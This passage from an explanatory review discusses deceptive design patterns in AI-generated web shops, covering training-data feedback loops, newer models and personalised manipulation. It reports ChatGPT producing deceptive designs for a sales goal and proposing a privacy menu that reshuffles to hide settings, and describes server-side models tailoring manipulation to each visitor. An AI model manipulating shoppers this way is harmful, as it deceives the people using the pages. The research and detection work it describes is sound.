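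Generated code can also keep outdated practices in use. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* reports 204 uses of officially discontinued programming functions in projects made with Lovable. It attributes them to models learning what was common when developers collected the training data and continuing to use it. A model might similarly keep producing a deceptive pattern for some time after a new law had removed it from most human-made shops. Nobody has tested this for interface designs.

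One advantage of central production is that a provider can change a default for every page its model writes from then on, which no one can do for thousands of designers who copy from each other. Pages already online would keep the pattern until their owners replaced them.

### When generated pages become training data

Shin and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which people publish generated pages and developers collect them as training data, so the next models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. They connect this to research on model collapse, in which models trained on generated data lose variety. Lin warns of a similar loop for deceptive patterns. Neither provides measurements, so the loop is conjecture for shop pages.

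It would also not necessarily make things worse. Suppose that a share *h* of human-made pages contain a deceptive pattern, that generated pages make up a share *s* of the training data, and that a model uses patterns *k* times as often as the pages it learned from. If *p* is the share of pages with a pattern in one round of training data, the share in the next round is:

p(next) = (1 − s) × h + s × k × p

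The table assumes that 10% of human-made pages have a pattern and that half of the training pages are generated. Both numbers are invented for illustration.

| Round of training data | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (human-made pages only) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| After two rounds | 10% | 14.4% | 20% |
| After three rounds | 10% | 15.8% | 25% |
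| Eventually | 10% | 20% | 55% |

A model that merely reproduces what it has seen leaves the rate unchanged. The rate rises only if the model adds patterns, and in the middle column it levels off because human-made pages keep diluting the generated ones. (In the last column it stops at 55% because by then every generated page has a pattern.)

Nobody knows the real value of *k*. Dividing the 52.5% of baseline components that Chen and colleagues found by the 11.1% of shops in *Dark Patterns at Scale* would not give a reliable estimate, because the two studies counted different things in different ways. The loop also requires that the pages go online, developers collect them, and the pattern survives any cleaning of the data. Loss of variety would probably also preserve common patterns, such as bright buttons, and remove unusual ones.

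### Do the findings hold for today's models?

Developers have since replaced the models tested in both main studies. There appears to be no published count, comparable to those by Krauß and colleagues or Chen and colleagues, of deceptive patterns in shop pages written by models from late 2025 or 2026. Current rates could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones.

The closest thing to a current test is Irmak's master's thesis of March 2026, which compares interfaces made with Bolt, Lovable and Replit. Irmak built a program that checks them against 15 rules and sorts its findings into confirmed violations, potential risks and points it can't evaluate. Six rules concern accessibility, six usability and only three ethical design, so the program can't replace a count based on the full ontology. In one example, a clinic interface made with Bolt, the program confirmed one violation (text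 with too little contrast) and flagged two possible usability problems. A corrective prompt fixed the contrast.

Lin's audit would come closer to the earlier studies, but it is still a proposal, although the statement refers to "our findings" in places. It would use neutral, business-oriented and creative prompts, plus an adversarial one that explicitly asks for a hard-to-complete cancellation process.

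The plan to have people check only the designs that software flags needs changing. The software would search for low contrast, unequal buttons and suspicious words, but not for missing information, so a form without a privacy notice might never reach a human reviewer. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged designs would show how much the software had missed.

Some of the older results probably still apply, because even a better model has no real deal to advertise unless someone supplies one. But the tools around the models have changed. An agent that can read a shop's stock records could write a true "Only 2 left". An agent that builds a whole application can also create patterns that can't exist in a single component, such as a charge that appears only at the last step. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* notes that evaluations often examine just the first page, although faults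 may appear only after a visitor navigates or fills in a form. A new count of deceptive patterns should therefore cover the entire checkout.

### Pages that adapt to each visitor

Krauß and colleagues predict a further change, which they call computational deceptive designs. So far, shops have usually shown every visitor the same deceptive pattern and relied on some percentage falling for it. In the predicted scenario, the shop's server runs a language model while a customer is browsing. The shop gives the model information from the customer's cookies and asks it to make that customer more likely to buy The Schu, and the model redesigns the page. It might show a deadline to a visitor in a hurry and reviews to a hesitant one. Krauß and colleagues also expect models to invent patterns and carry existing ones into new settings, such as virtual reality.

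Krauß and colleagues write that the basic mechanisms for this are "already in place and thriving". Their study supports part of that claim. Given a plain sales goal, ChatGPT produced deceptive designs. When asked for new patterns, its suggestions included a privacy menu that changes its layout at every login so users can't find the setting they want. But the shoe-shop pages were the same for every visitor, and ChatGPT had no information about any customer. The study did not test whether a model can work out what would sway a particular person.

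*Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (Pandey, 2026) describes adaptive patterns, such as buttons that move and prompts timed for when users are tired, as though they were already emerging, but it offers only an argument with hypothetical examples. The paper's only measurements are of a dark-pattern detector, which had 91% precision and 88% recall on 2,100 web pages. These measurements don't show how many of the pages adapted to visitors, or whether AI had generated any of them.

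The program checks for some relevant signs, such as a prompt that appears more often the longer a user hesitates. But half of the pages it was tested on contained dark patterns. If only 11.1% did, as in the estimate for human-made shops, the same error rates would mean that only about 56% of the pages it flagged contained dark patterns.

Krauß and colleagues themselves cite evidence against the forecast. In 2020, Narayanan and colleagues reported that personalised deceptive patterns were rare in practice, "presumably because companies are busy picking lower-hanging fruits". That reason may be weaker now that language models have made it cheaper to write a different page for each visitor. But a shop would still have to pay to run the model on every visit and wait for the result, while an ordinary fake countdown costs almost nothing to run.

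If such pages became common, recognising the manipulation might not protect people much. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which is mainly about manipulation in chatbots, cites research in which users who recognised a manipulative design still said it had influenced them. Regulation would also be harder, because a screenshot would record only what one visitor saw.

Researchers could use a simulated shop to test the central assumption that tailoring makes deceptive designs more effective. They could show some volunteers a standard page with a countdown and others a page that a model had adapted to their browsing, then compare what each group bought and whether they regretted it. If the two groups behaved alike, shops would have little reason to pay for the adapted version.
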